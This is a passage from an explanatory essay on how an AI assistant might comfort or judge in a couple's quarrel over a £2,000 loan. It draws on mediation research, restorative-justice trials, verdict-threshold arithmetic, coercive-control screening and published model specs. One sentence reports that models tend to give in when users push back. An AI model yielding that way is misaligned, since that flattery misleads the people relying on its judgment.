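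Suppose Owen confides that his brother needed the £2,000 for gambling debts. The assistant shouldn't tell Nadia. It can ask Owen what he is willing to let her know, perhaps only that the need was urgent and that his brother was ashamed of it. It also shouldn't urge Nadia to be generous because of what it has learned, since she wouldn't know what the advice was based on. If the couple want a ruling, the assistant should tell Owen that it can't count the debts in his favour unless Nadia has a chance to respond.

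A secret that makes the agreement false is harder to handle. Suppose the couple are about to settle how Owen will repay the £2,000, and he privately mentions a second loan of £3,000. If the assistant helps them finish the plan, it helps him deceive her. It should tell him that it won't continue with the plan until he has told her about the second loan. Nadia may guess that something is wrong when the work stops, so both need to know the rule before either confides anything: "I won't repeat what you tell me privately, but I won't help you finish an agreement that I know rests on something untrue."

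If Nadia confides that she is afraid of Owen, her safety comes before fairness to him. The assistant shouldn't hint to him about what she said or go on as if the two of them could bargain freely. It can end the joint conversation without giving him a reason and help her find support separately. Maryland's courts don't order parents into mediation in cases of abuse, so the custody study is no reason to keep a frightened person in mediation.

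A human mediator can keep a secret by staying quiet, but an assistant's ability to keep one also depends on how the product handles conversations. If the couple share an account, Owen may be able to read Nadia's private conversation, or the assistant may remember what she wrote and mention it to him. If the assistant can't keep the conversations separate, it should warn each of them not to write anything the other shouldn't see.

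### Nadia and Owen in one conversation

Suppose neither of them is afraid and they use the assistant together. It could ask each what happened with the money and then say back what it has understood: "Nadia, it sounds as if finding out from a message hurt more than losing the £2,000. Owen, it sounds as if you felt you couldn't refuse your brother. Have I got that right?" This comforts both a little without ruling on who was right, and the question at the end lets them correct the assistant.

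The assistant can leave some of the comforting to the partners. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, prompting partners to support each other made them feel closer, but those couples weren't quarrelling. Someone who has just been accused may not be ready to console his accuser, so the assistant could wait until Owen has told his side and then ask what he would like to say to Nadia about how she found out.

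The AI should also be careful about explaining Owen to her. With him there, it can ask him about his motives instead of guessing. In the custody study, explaining one parent to the other was one of the directing methods, which as a group were associated with parents feeling less respected. This may be a problem for Zamir's "equal partiality", which requires the mediator to help each side understand the other. But the group also included enforcing rules and siding with one parent, so explaining may not have been what parents disliked.

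Next, the assistant can ask for solutions: "What would each of you want to happen the next time someone in the family asks for money?" If Owen suggests that they consult each other about anything over £200, it can ask Nadia whether she would accept that, and then ask them both about the money that has already gone. If they get stuck, it might offer two options: Owen could replace the £2,000 from his own account, or his brother could repay the joint savings in monthly instalments. The first option assumes that Owen is responsible for the money if his brother never pays. The assistant should point this out, because otherwise it would be ruling on that question without telling them.

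They may still ask who was wrong. The research on mediators gives the assistant no strong reason to refuse to answer, since mediators' opinions had mixed effects and often none, but it gives more reason against pressing an opinion. If the assistant tells Owen that he should have asked Nadia first and he disagrees, it can explain why and listen to his answer, but it shouldn't keep arguing until he gives in.

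Before giving an opinion, the assistant could ask Owen whether he would do anything differently, and ask Nadia the same about reading his messages. In the civil study, people whose mediators did more reflecting and eliciting were more likely to report that the other person had taken responsibility or apologized. If Owen says, "I knew you'd say no, and I should have told you anyway," he answers much of what Nadia asked on the first evening, and she most needed to hear it from him.

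## What restorative justice shows about support and accountability

Restorative justice is a response to wrongdoing in which those harmed and those responsible discuss the harm and how to repair it. It usually starts from an admission like Owen's. It looks like a promising model for an assistant because it supports the person who was hurt and still holds someone responsible, while the facilitator doesn't rule on blame. Nearly all the evidence comes from crimes and school discipline, so the model needs some adapting before it can help a couple with £2,000 missing from their savings.

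### From admission to agreement

Researchers have tested the conference more than any other form of restorative justice. Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2013), in *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims*, define it as a planned meeting at which offenders, victims, and their families and friends decide what the offender should do to repair the harm. A trained facilitator runs the meeting. One version is the Maori family group conference, which New Zealand made the basis of its youth justice system in 1989.

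The offender first has to accept responsibility for the crime. The facilitator then talks to the offender and the victim separately, explains what will happen and asks whether they consent. At the meeting, everyone sits in a circle in a private room. The offender describes what he did and how the crime affected him, and the victim and the others describe the harm it caused. The facilitator asks how he might repair the harm only after they have finished. The group usually reaches an agreement, which the facilitator writes up during a break. The offender signs it, and it goes to a court or police unit that can encourage him to keep it. The meeting takes one to three hours, sometimes longer.

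Preparing for a restorative justice meeting can take longer than the meeting itself. *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2024) describes Make-it-Right, a San Francisco programme for teenagers facing felony charges such as burglary or assault. A coordinator first decides whether she would feel confident putting the teenager in front of the person he harmed. If he won't take responsibility, his case goes back to the prosecutor. Otherwise, she spends about five hours preparing him and another two or three with the victim and his family.

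The offender also writes a letter of apology, in which he has to address questions such as what he would do differently and how he will make up for the harm. He opens the conference by reading it aloud. The agreement might include money for the victim, community service or tutoring. A caseworker meets him every week to check his progress. Some victims consent to the conference but don't want to attend, so a friend, a relative or someone who has suffered a similar crime takes their place.

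### Disapproving of what someone did without rejecting them

Much of the theory behind conferences comes from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who wants wrongdoers to be able to see themselves as good people who did something bad. His 1989 book *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* distinguishes two ways of expressing disapproval. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act, respects the person and ends in forgiveness. Stigmatizing shaming treats the person as bad and gives them no way to regain acceptance. "You hid this from Nadia, and I'd have expected better of you" is closer to reintegrative shaming, while "You're a liar" is stigmatizing. Braithwaite predicted that reintegrative shaming would reduce crime and stigmatizing shaming would increase it.

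So his theory combines support with judgment. He even counts a guilty verdict as a legitimate ritual of disapproval, as long as another ritual follows to welcome the person back.

"Shaming" is an unfortunate word for this, and some of the criticism is about the word itself. Harris and Maruna (2006), in *Shame, shaming and restorative justice*, quote the prison psychologist James Gilligan, who said that shame and humiliation had provoked every serious act of violence he had seen. But by shaming he meant mockery and scorn, which Braithwaite also opposes. Braithwaite's definition covers any disapproval that is meant to cause remorse or does cause it, including a parent's quiet talk with a child about how someone else felt.

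Gabrielle Maxwell and Allison Morris, who studied New Zealand's conferences, object more seriously that these conferences are not meant to express disapproval at all. Morris thinks remorse comes from the empathy offenders feel when they hear what they did to someone, and that offenders may take even well-meant disapproval as rejection. The two sides differ less in practice. John and Valerie Braithwaite wrote in 2001 that the "genius" of a good conference is to "only confront wrongdoing indirectly", by asking people how the crime affected them and leaving the wrongdoer to draw the conclusion and apologize.

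A revised version of the theory explains why disapproval can fail. Forsyth and Valerie Braithwaite write in *From reintegrative shaming to restorative institutional hybridity* (2020) that disapproval should come from people the offender respects, and that he has to agree that he did harm and feel that the disapproval, on balance, offers him a way back. Offenders who don't resolve their shame tend to blame other people and to be less convinced that they did wrong.

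An assistant can easily follow the advice about wording. It could tell Owen, "You should have asked Nadia before you lent the money. You were trying to look after your brother, and you can still put this right with her." But it can't do the rest of what the theory requires. Owen may not care about disapproval from software, particularly if Nadia consulted it. The assistant also can't end that disapproval, because only Nadia can forgive him.

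There is also less evidence for the theory than for conferences. Harris (2006), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, interviewed 720 people in Australia who had attended a court case or a conference for drink-driving. Those who perceived more disapproval reported more shame-related emotion, but the relationship was more complex than he expected. Strang and colleagues say that trials of conferences test a policy and can't show which theory explains the results.

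### What the trials found about crime

Strang and colleagues' review, published by the Campbell Collaboration, combines ten randomized trials from Australia, Britain and the United States, with 1,879 offenders. In every trial, the victim and the offender had agreed to meet before they were randomly assigned to have a conference or not. The review uses intention-to-treat analysis, which counts people in the group they were assigned to, whether or not their conference took place.

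Over the next two years, the conference groups had fewer convictions (or arrests, in one trial). The gap between the two groups was 0.155 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold for a "small" effect but unlikely to be due to chance. The conference group had the lower count in nine of the ten trials.

The differences for victims were much larger.

| What victims reported | Trials | Conference group | Comparison group |
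|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with how the justice system dealt with the offence | Seven in Britain | 72% | 60% |
| Received an apology | Two in Canberra | 72% | 19% |
| Thought the apology sincere | London robberies | 79% | 11% |
| Expected the offender to do it to them again | Two in Canberra | 5% | 18% |
| Would harm the offender if they had the chance | Canberra violent crimes | 9% | 45% |

These figures are less reliable than the ones for reoffending. The trials randomized offenders or cases, not victims, and the researchers couldn't interview every victim. In London they reached victims in 59% of the conference cases and 42% of the others, and those who agreed to talk may not have been typical. Still, the gap in apologies is so wide that missing interviews could hardly explain all of it. The gap is also expected, since offenders are asked to apologize at a conference but usually not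 in court.

Conferences can also do harm. The conference group reoffended more in only one of the ten trials, which covered property crime by young people in Canberra. Strang and colleagues report an "extremely toxic" effect there on Aboriginal offenders, whose offending rose sharply. Victims who had been told to expect a conference but never got one were among the most dissatisfied. This is a small reason for an assistant not to encourage Nadia to count on a heartfelt talk with Owen before anyone has asked him.

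Newer reviews cover more studies of young people, but the studies are weaker. Kimbrell, Wilson and Olaghere (2023), in *Restorative justice programs and practices in juvenile justice*, combined 57 studies and found less reoffending after restorative programmes, with an effect size of g = 0.23 (read like the figure above). In the 18 randomized evaluations, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The results were more promising for how satisfied victims and young people were and how fair they found the process.

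*The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people* (Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies for the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works to prevent youth violence. Restorative justice reduced reoffending by about 12% among everyone assigned to it, whether or not they took part. If 50 in every 100 young people would otherwise have reoffended, about 44 would. The reduction was about 15% among those who took part. Skinner and colleagues rate the evidence for both figures as low, because most of the studies had serious weaknesses and their results varied widely. They also found that programmes did better the more restorative they were, for example if they prepared people beforehand and included their supporters.

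Make-it-Right produced the most striking result. In the trial, 99 teenagers were randomly assigned to the programme and 44 to ordinary prosecution. Within six months, police had rearrested 43% of the prosecuted group and about 24% of the programme group, and after four years the gap in rearrests was 27 percentage points. Only 53% of the teenagers in the programme completed it, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. But the comparison group was small, and Skinner and colleagues judged an earlier version of the study to be at high risk of bias.

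Make-it-Right has another limitation, which it shares with much of this research. Teenagers who completed the programme never faced charges, so they benefited both from a conference and from staying out of court. Skinner and colleagues note that going through court can itself increase offending. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Principles in Juvenile Justice* (2017), found that the largest reductions came from cautioning young people or diverting them from court. Owen isn't facing prosecution, so any benefit that comes from avoiding it doesn't apply to him.

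### What happened in schools

Restorative justice has had modest results in schools, where conflicts are more like a couple's quarrel because the people involved have to keep seeing each other and the offences are often minor.

*Effects of the Learning Together intervention on bullying and aggression* (Bonell, Allen and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest English trial, which randomized 40 secondary schools. Half trained their staff in restorative practice, set up an action group and taught social and emotional skills. After three years, students in those schools reported slightly less bullying (effect size 0.08) but no less aggression. Some comparison schools also used restorative practices, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

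According to IIRP, the graduate school that supplied the programme, a two-year trial in Pittsburgh compared 22 schools that adopted restorative practices with 22 that didn't. Chalkbeat's *Major new study finds restorative justice led to safer schools* (2019) reports that students spent fewer days suspended and teachers felt their schools were safer, but Black students' test scores suffered. *Adolescent exposure to restorative practices and their perceptions of support* (Gregory, Huang and Ward-Seidel, 2024) reports on a trial with 2,248 students at 18 American schools, which found no improvement after one year in how students saw their school's climate.

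Chicago's results were better, though the schools were not randomized. *From Retributive to Restorative* (Adukia, Feigenberg and Momeni, 2025) found that suspensions and arrests fell after the city's schools adopted restorative practices, mainly among Black students. Arrests outside school fell by an estimated 15%, and average test scores did not fall. These results suggest that students behaved differently, not only that schools suspended them less often.

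All of these studies measured whole schools, where many students may never have sat in a conference, so they provide little evidence about what one good conversation does for the two people in it. The English trial's best evidence on that is an anecdote, published by LSHTM, the university that led the trial. A boy who had hurt another student told researchers that when he saw the other student at the table with eyes red from crying, "it just came to me and just shocked me".

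### Whether an assistant should withhold verdicts as facilitators do

It might seem from this that an assistant should ask questions and keep its opinion of Owen to itself, as a facilitator would. Facilitators don't rule on who was wrong. They ask questions, the person who was hurt describes the harm, and the person responsible comes to his own conclusion. Victims prefer this to court, and an apology Owen decides to make himself is worth more to Nadia than one a third party extracts.

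A facilitator can stay silent about guilt because that question is already settled. Every offender in Strang and colleagues' ten trials had accepted responsibility, and in six of the trials they had also pleaded guilty in court or were already serving a sentence. In San Francisco, a prosecutor had decided to bring charges before anyone mentioned a conference. But Nadia is asking the assistant whether Owen did wrong, which the people at a conference take for granted.

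If Owen says, "I told her about it in March," a restorative justice conference can't help the couple. Restorative justice relies on another institution, such as San Francisco's prosecutor, to deal with disputed guilt, and the assistant has no such institution to refer them to.

The trials also can't show what happens when nobody judges. Strang and colleagues classify eight of the ten as adding a conference to the ordinary process, and the effect size in those was 0.19. In the other two, the conference replaced prosecution, and the average effect was practically zero because one trial went well and the other badly. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the firmest evidence is for judgment with a conference added, which is a poor basis for telling an assistant to avoid judgment.

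Nadia's situation also differs in that she is writing alone, on the same evening she found the messages. A conference brings together both people, or at least someone who can speak for the victim, after hours of preparation. Strang and colleagues warn that their review does not support quick resolutions at the scene of an incident. The people in these trials had also agreed to meet, so the evidence does not cover a couple in which one partner refuses to discuss the matter.

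Asking the questions used in a restorative conference while withholding a verdict could be worse than giving one. Suppose Owen thinks he did nothing wrong, and the assistant asks him, "How do you think your actions have harmed Nadia, and what will you do to repair that?" The question assumes he harmed her, so he can't answer it without accepting the charge or seeming callous. It would be fairer to start with, "Nadia thinks you should have asked her first. Do you agree?"

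This doesn't mean the assistant should start with a verdict. Most of the victims in the Canberra court group hadn't received an apology even after the courts dealt with their offenders, so a third party's judgment is a poor substitute for an admission. If Owen admits that he should have told her, the assistant's opinion adds very little. If he disputes it, restorative justice gives no guidance, and the assistant has to meet the ordinary requirements of a fair verdict, such as hearing his side and giving reasons.

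### What Nadia and Owen can borrow

Once Owen has said, "I should have told you anyway," the sequence of a restorative conference becomes useful. He describes what he did, from his brother's first call to the transfer. Nadia then says what it was like to find out, and they don't discuss repayment until she has finished. People who feel guilty often rush to offer a remedy, and Owen may try to replace the money before he has understood what upset her. In Canberra, almost 90% of victims wanted an apology, while fewer than half wanted money.

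After that, Owen should be the first to suggest how to put things right. He might offer to pay back £200 a month for ten months and to tell Nadia whenever his brother asks for more. She can accept this, change it or say that it misses the point. The assistant can write down what they agree and suggest a date to review it, which is a modest version of San Francisco's weekly meetings. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Practices* found, across eight tests, that offenders in restorative programmes were more likely to pay or do what they had agreed to. People who volunteer for such programmes may be more reliable to begin with, but it seems plausible that Owen would stick to a plan he proposed himself.

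A conference treats one person as the offender throughout, which doesn't suit a quarrel in which Nadia also read Owen's private messages. The couple could repeat the steps, with Nadia speaking first about reading the messages and Owen then saying how that felt. It is better to keep the two conversations separate, because otherwise they trade admissions ("I'll apologize for the loan if you apologize for the phone") and neither of them hears about the harm they did.

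If Nadia is on her own, the assistant can help with her half of the preparation, which is to work out what hurt most, what she would like Owen to do, and how she will tell him about the messages. It shouldn't play Owen and apologize to her. San Francisco's stand-ins represented victims, who could send a statement or talk to their stand-in beforehand, but nobody stood in for the accused. Nadia couldn't learn whether Owen is sorry from a remorseful speech that the assistant made up.

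Real apologies can also be insincere. The San Francisco teenagers had to write theirs and faced a felony charge if they dropped out. Skinner and colleagues point out that children may feel pushed into taking part to avoid a worse penalty. In the London burglary trial, 96% of victims in the conference group received an apology, but only 57% thought it sincere. An assistant that drafts a moving apology for Owen would add to this problem, because Nadia couldn't tell how much of it was his. It can instead ask him the San Francisco program's questions, such as what he would do differently, and leave his wording alone, even if it is clumsy.

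The injured person can come under pressure too. Forsyth and Braithwaite describe an Afghan ritual, Nanawate, in which an offender may arrive at the victim's house with a rope around his neck and another around the neck of a goat, and hand over a sword. In theory the victim may choose which of them to kill, but everyone expects forgiveness, and elders may hold the Koran open at the verse that recommends it. Forsyth and Braithwaite think such rituals can heal people, and admire the courage they require. An assistant that says "Owen has apologized. Can you forgive him now?" puts similar, though much milder, pressure on Nadia, because yes is the only gracious answer, and she may need to see a few repayments before she can forgive him.

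Harsh questioning is a danger for Owen. Skinner and colleagues warn that aggressive questions from victims or their supporters can make offenders defiant, which may lead to more offending. Strang and colleagues mention Peter Woolf, a prolific burglar who had nightmares for years after a long conference at which two of his victims vented their fury. Nadia is entitled to be angry, and the assistant shouldn't ask her to soften her anger for Owen's comfort. But if she has asked "How could you do this to me?" four times and he has started giving one-word answers, the assistant could ask her what she still wants to know.

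People also don't come to these meetings as equals. The San Francisco victims were 35 on average, about twice the age of the teenagers, and most were of a different race or ethnicity from them. Skinner and colleagues note that young people with poor communication skills may struggle to follow what is going on or to express themselves. Two adults may be unequal simply because one speaks more fluently. If Owen apologizes beautifully and Nadia can only say that she feels sick, the assistant shouldn't assume from his eloquence that the matter is settled. It could ask him what he will do the next time his brother calls, and give her until the next day to decide whether that is enough.

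## When to comfort, when to judge, and how to change over

Unlike at a restorative conference, where someone has already accepted responsibility, nobody has admitted anything when Nadia writes to an assistant on the evening she finds the messages. The assistant has to decide how to respond from what she has typed so far. Six considerations affect that decision. The table covers all but danger, which calls for something other than comfort or a verdict.

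| Consideration | Favours comfort | Favours a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What she asks for | "I just need to tell someone" | "Be honest, was he wrong?" |
| Who is present | Nadia alone | Nadia and Owen, after both have spoken |
| How much the assistant knows | Only her story | A document, or facts they both accept |
| Whether an agreed rule applies | They never discussed loans | They agreed to ask about anything over £500 |
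| What she will do with the answer | Leave Owen tonight because of it | Work out what to say to him |

### Which considerations override the others

Danger overrides the other considerations. Nadia can recover from a poor answer about £2,000, but perhaps not from going back to someone who hits her. Danger also makes the other considerations unreliable. If she is afraid of Owen, she can't speak freely when he is present, a rule he forced on her isn't one she accepted, and she may ask only for what will keep him calm.

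If nobody is in danger, the assistant should do what Nadia asks, as long as it says only what the facts support. She may not want a verdict tonight, and she can turn one down even if the facts would support it. But the assistant shouldn't give an unsupported verdict because she asks for one, since it learns nothing about Owen from her request.

The assistant can judge with fewer facts when the couple has already agreed on a rule. If they had a £500 limit, the assistant can say whether Owen seems to have broken it without knowing what his brother told him. If they had no rule, the assistant has to use its own standard. Owen's presence matters mostly because he can correct the facts and dispute the rule, but the assistant can still make a narrow, provisional judgment without him.

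Sometimes the assistant should speak up even though Nadia has asked only for comfort. Suppose she is about to forward Owen's private messages to his mother. That would affect him, and she couldn't undo it, so the assistant should tell her why it thinks she should wait.

### How sure the assistant should be

Some invented values show how much evidence a verdict needs. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one costs 4, and saying nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that Owen bears most of the blame, the average value of telling Nadia so is:

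(*p* × 1) − ((1 − *p*) × 4) = 5*p* − 4

The value of a verdict is above zero only if *p* is above 80%. From Nadia's story alone, the assistant put *p* at 54%, which makes the value −1.3. The written agreement raised *p* to 81% (80.6% before rounding), which makes the value about 0.03, just above zero. If a wrong verdict counted as −5, the threshold would be 83% and the assistant should withhold its verdict.

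In general, if a wrong verdict does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for giving a verdict is *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). The threshold therefore depends on what Nadia plans to do with the answer. If she only wants to know whether to raise the loan at breakfast, *c* might be 2, and 67% would be enough. If she will pack a bag tonight because of the answer, *c* might be 19, and the assistant would need to be 95% sure.

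The same arithmetic applies to clearing Owen. With the original values, the assistant could tell Nadia that he doesn't bear most of the blame if the chance that he does fell below 20%. Between 20% and 80%, it should neither blame nor clear him. Nadia's text exempting family emergencies lowered the chance that he bears most of the blame to 41%, so the assistant would have reason to withdraw a verdict against him, but not to clear him.

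A safety warning needs far less evidence. Suppose that missing a real danger does 50 units of harm and a needless warning does 1. The assistant should then warn Nadia whenever 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the chance that she is in danger. This is true when *p* is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If 100 people each face a 2% risk, two of them will be in danger on average. Warning everyone then does 98 units of harm through 98 needless warnings, while warning nobody does 100 through two missed dangers.

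At that threshold, the assistant gives 49 needless warnings for every useful one, so the warning has to be mild. "Are you ever afraid of him?" followed by a helpline number would do little harm to a couple who are only arguing about money. "You're in danger and you need to get out" would do much more than 1 unit of harm if it were wrong. It also judges Owen, which a warning doesn't need to do.

The sums leave out the harm that silence can do, since Nadia may start to doubt a well-founded complaint. If that harm is 0.5, the threshold for a verdict falls from 80% to 70%. The sums also combine gains and losses that fall on different people. Nadia gets most of the benefit of a correct verdict, while Owen bears most of the harm of a mistaken one, and he never agreed to that risk. Even if the assistant is 95% sure, it hasn't heard Owen's side, so it should still call its view provisional.

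Even at 54%, the assistant can also give a conditional verdict instead of choosing between a single verdict and silence. No assistant can measure these chances to the nearest percentage point, but the useful result is the gap between 80% and 2%, which would remain large under most plausible values.

### Changing stance openly

Before the assistant moves from comforting Nadia to judging Owen, it should tell her and ask whether she wants it to. Otherwise she may mistake the judgment for more sympathy, or decide afterwards that the sympathy was only meant to soften her up. The assistant must accept "not tonight" as an answer.

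The assistant should then discuss her feelings and Owen's conduct in separate sentences. "You're right to be hurt by what he did to you" combines them, so Nadia can't accept the sympathy without also accepting the accusation. The assistant should also tell her what it doesn't know. If she objects, it should listen for new facts and keep its view if there aren't any, since models tend to give in when users push back.

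Suppose Nadia writes that she can't stop rereading the messages. The assistant replies, "That's a horrible way to find out. You don't have to settle anything tonight. Do you want to tell me what happened?" She explains at length, then asks whether he betrayed her or she is overreacting.

"So far I've mostly been listening," the AI answers. "I can tell you what I think about the loan, though it may not be what you're hoping for. Do you want that now?" She says yes. "It makes sense that you're this upset," the AI says. "Whether Owen did wrong is a separate question, and I can't answer it yet because I don't know what you two had agreed about the savings."

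Nadia writes, "Anyone else would say he betrayed me. You're supposed to be helping." The assistant replies, "I know that's frustrating, but I haven't learned anything new about the loan, so my answer is the same. Did you ever set a limit on what either of you could spend without asking?"

Nadia finds the written agreement and pastes it in. "That does change my answer," the assistant says. "Going by this, he should have asked you first, unless you'd made an exception or had both stopped keeping to it. I wouldn't call it a betrayal without knowing why he didn't ask. I'm also concerned about your reading his messages. Shall we talk about that now or tomorrow?" She chooses tomorrow, so the assistant leaves the subject alone and keeps the criticism out of its advice.

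The next day, the couple want to talk to the assistant together. Before they start a new conversation, it asks Nadia if it can tell Owen what it said to her about the loan, and she agrees. It begins, "Owen, I've already told Nadia that I thought you should have asked her first. I hadn't heard from you, so I may have got that wrong. What happened with the money?" It leaves Nadia to tell him how she found out.

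Owen explains that his brother was about to lose his flat, and shows the text where Nadia wrote, "Family emergencies don't count." The assistant responds, "I hadn't seen that. I can no longer say you broke the agreement. Nadia, what did you mean by an emergency?" She meant someone in hospital, while Owen thought it covered anything urgent. Nadia may feel that the assistant has changed sides, so it should add that the text changed its view of the agreement, and that finding out the way she did was still a shock.

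If Nadia had refused to let the assistant tell Owen about the earlier conversation, it could still have helped them talk. But it shouldn't have given a ruling, because Owen would have believed it was considering the matter for the first time.

### When one partner may be controlling the other

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person dominates another, for example by monitoring them, cutting them off from friends or controlling their money. It doesn't have to involve violence, and it has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015. Suppose Nadia mentions that Owen keeps her bank card, checks her phone every night and stops speaking to her for days after she visits her sister. She asks how to bring up the loan without setting him off. Each detail could have an innocent explanation, and she has asked only for help with a conversation, so an assistant could easily treat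 this as another quarrel about money.

Mediators try to find out about abuse before they bring a couple together. Family mediators in England and Wales normally meet each person alone first, and if they learn of abuse, they may decide that mediation is unsuitable or keep the two in separate rooms. Good screeners ask about particular behaviour, since people often don't describe what is happening to them as abuse. Nadia can easily say no to "Is Owen abusive?", but she is more likely to give an informative answer to "What happens if you spend money without telling him?" American researchers designed a questionnaire of this kind, called the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns.

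Because Owen checks her phone, the assistant should first ask whether he could read the conversation. It can then describe the pattern without diagnosing him: "Keeping your card, checking your phone and punishing you for seeing your sister can together be a form of control. I can't tell how much danger you're in, but a domestic abuse helpline can help you work that out." It shouldn't propose a joint conversation or encourage her to confront him. It also shouldn't simply tell her to leave, because violence can get worse when someone leaves, and she may need an expert to help her plan.

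The controlling partner may also be the one typing. If Nadia reads Owen's messages every day and wants the assistant to agree that his objections prove he is hiding something, a verdict in her favour gives her another way to control him. Mediators can screen both people. An assistant that hears only from Nadia cannot, but it can ask her whether Owen has told her to stop and what she did when he objected. Some helplines also advise people who are worried about their own behaviour.

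Models may be weakest where the signs are indirect. Axios reports that the company Mpathic tested six major models, partly with 300 role-played conversations about suicide designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They also did less well on eating disorders, where the tests included warning signs that users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. Controlling behavior can similarly look like careful budgeting or concern, so models seem likely to struggle with it too, although Mpathic didn't test this.

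OpenAI has made progress on the related problem of recognizing users' distress and guiding them towards support in the real world. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT do this. An update that October reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. But that work concerned the user's own state of mind, and someone who has lived with a controlling partner for years may describe the relationship calmly.

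### When someone admits too little or too much

Suppose Owen writes to his own assistant before Nadia knows about the loan. He says he lent his brother the money, told her it was still in the account, and now wants a message that will make her think she misread the bank statement. He adds that she is controlling about money and asks the assistant to back him up.

The assistant has heard only from him, but people rarely invent facts that make them look bad, so it can take his word that he lied. It hardly needs Nadia's side to say that lying to her about their savings was wrong. It doesn't have to wait for permission to say so either, because he has asked it to take part in the deception. It could tell him, "I won't help you convince her that she misread it. You lied to her about money that belongs to both of you, and this would make it worse. I can help you tell her the truth tonight." But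 his claim that she is controlling serves his interests, so it needs evidence.

Self-blame looks similar but calls for the opposite response. If Nadia writes, "I drove him to hide it, I'm impossible about money," she is judging herself, not admitting a fact that the assistant can rely on. The assistant should ask what she did. If she once objected to an expensive holiday, it can tell her that this didn't force Owen to hide a loan. If she shouted at him for an hour whenever he spent £20, she may have a point about her own behaviour, though he still chose what to tell her.

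The assistant can usually trust what people admit to doing more than their conclusions about their guilt. But a frightened person may confess to things that never happened, because agreeing with a partner's accusations has become the safest thing to do. When self-blame comes with signs of fear, the assistant should ask about safety before it discusses fault.

### When both of them demand a ruling

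Nadia and Owen may get tired of questions and tell the assistant to decide. Their joint request gives it the authority it lacked when Nadia wrote alone, and since both of them can object immediately, a mistake may do less harm. If the harm is 2 instead of 4, the threshold falls to 67%. The assistant still needs to know that neither of them is asking out of fear, so it should first offer each a private conversation, as a mediator would.

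The AI can then ask them to agree on the question they want answered. It might be able to answer "Was Owen wrong to lend the money without asking?" but not "Which of us is the problem?" It should also ask each of them, "What will you do if my answer goes against you?" If Owen says he would ignore it, a ruling would only give Nadia something to use against him, and they would do better to discuss repayment.

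After the text about emergencies, the assistant's figure is 41%, so it can't say who bears most of the blame, however often they ask. It also shouldn't declare them equally responsible to keep the peace, because nothing they have said supports that verdict. The assistant could rule on the parts it can judge: "Your exception never defined an emergency, so I can't say that Owen broke it. Owen, you should have told Nadia the same day. Nadia, you should have asked him about the money before you read his messages." If either of them disputes this, the assistant should consider their reasons.

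Some couples may want less than a ruling. A couple in their forties told The New York Times that they use ChatGPT as a mediator during heated arguments because it slows the conversation down (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). Typing a sentence and waiting for a reply may help slow it down, whatever the reply is.

### What developers tell their models to do

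The companies' published rules support much of this approach but leave the hardest choices to the model. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that when someone asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the person think by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons. That is sensible for a decision that belongs to the user, but Nadia is asking about something that has already happened, and the assistant can't answer her because it lacks information, which she can sometimes supply. If it applied the same rule to questions of blame, it would still be weighing pros and cons after she had shown it the written agreement.

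*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the Spec includes an example of comfort without agreement. A user complains, "I hate my coworker. He types so slow." OpenAI (2025) approves a reply that says this sounds frustrating and rejects one that makes fun of the coworker. OpenAI is right to distinguish sympathy from mockery, but this case is easy because nobody needs to know whether the coworker has wronged anyone.

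OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the document around five values a year later. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should approach questions objectively by default. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it. Nadia's distress therefore doesn't count as a request to take her side. If she writes, "Make the best case that he betrayed me," the assistant can do so, but it should tell her that this is her best case and not its own opinion. OpenAI also defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which would include Owen.

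The new version also deals with what people may want later. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret, on reflection, sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. So the assistant could tell Nadia, "You may feel differently about this message in the morning," and then help her write it if she still wants to send it.

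Under the new guidance, as Mowshowitz describes it, a model should use what it remembers about the user silently or naturally where possible. That makes sense for her taste in films, but it could cause trouble in a dispute. If the assistant has become more suspicious of the loan because it remembers months of complaints about Owen's brother, it should tell her so: "I'm partly going on what you've told me about his brother before."

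Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. A model with good character might handle an unforeseen quarrel better than one with a list of rules. But Nadia and Owen could more easily tell whether an assistant had broken a rule than whether it had shown poor character.

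In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who also serve people who disagree deeply. Anthropic asks Claude to use neutral words instead of loaded ones and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but also not to avoid uncomfortable truths. The passage is mainly about public controversies, but in a quarrel it would mean writing "without telling you" instead of "secretly". It helps less with Nadia's question, because a judge has to give a verdict and many mediators refuse to, even though both are supposed to be fair.

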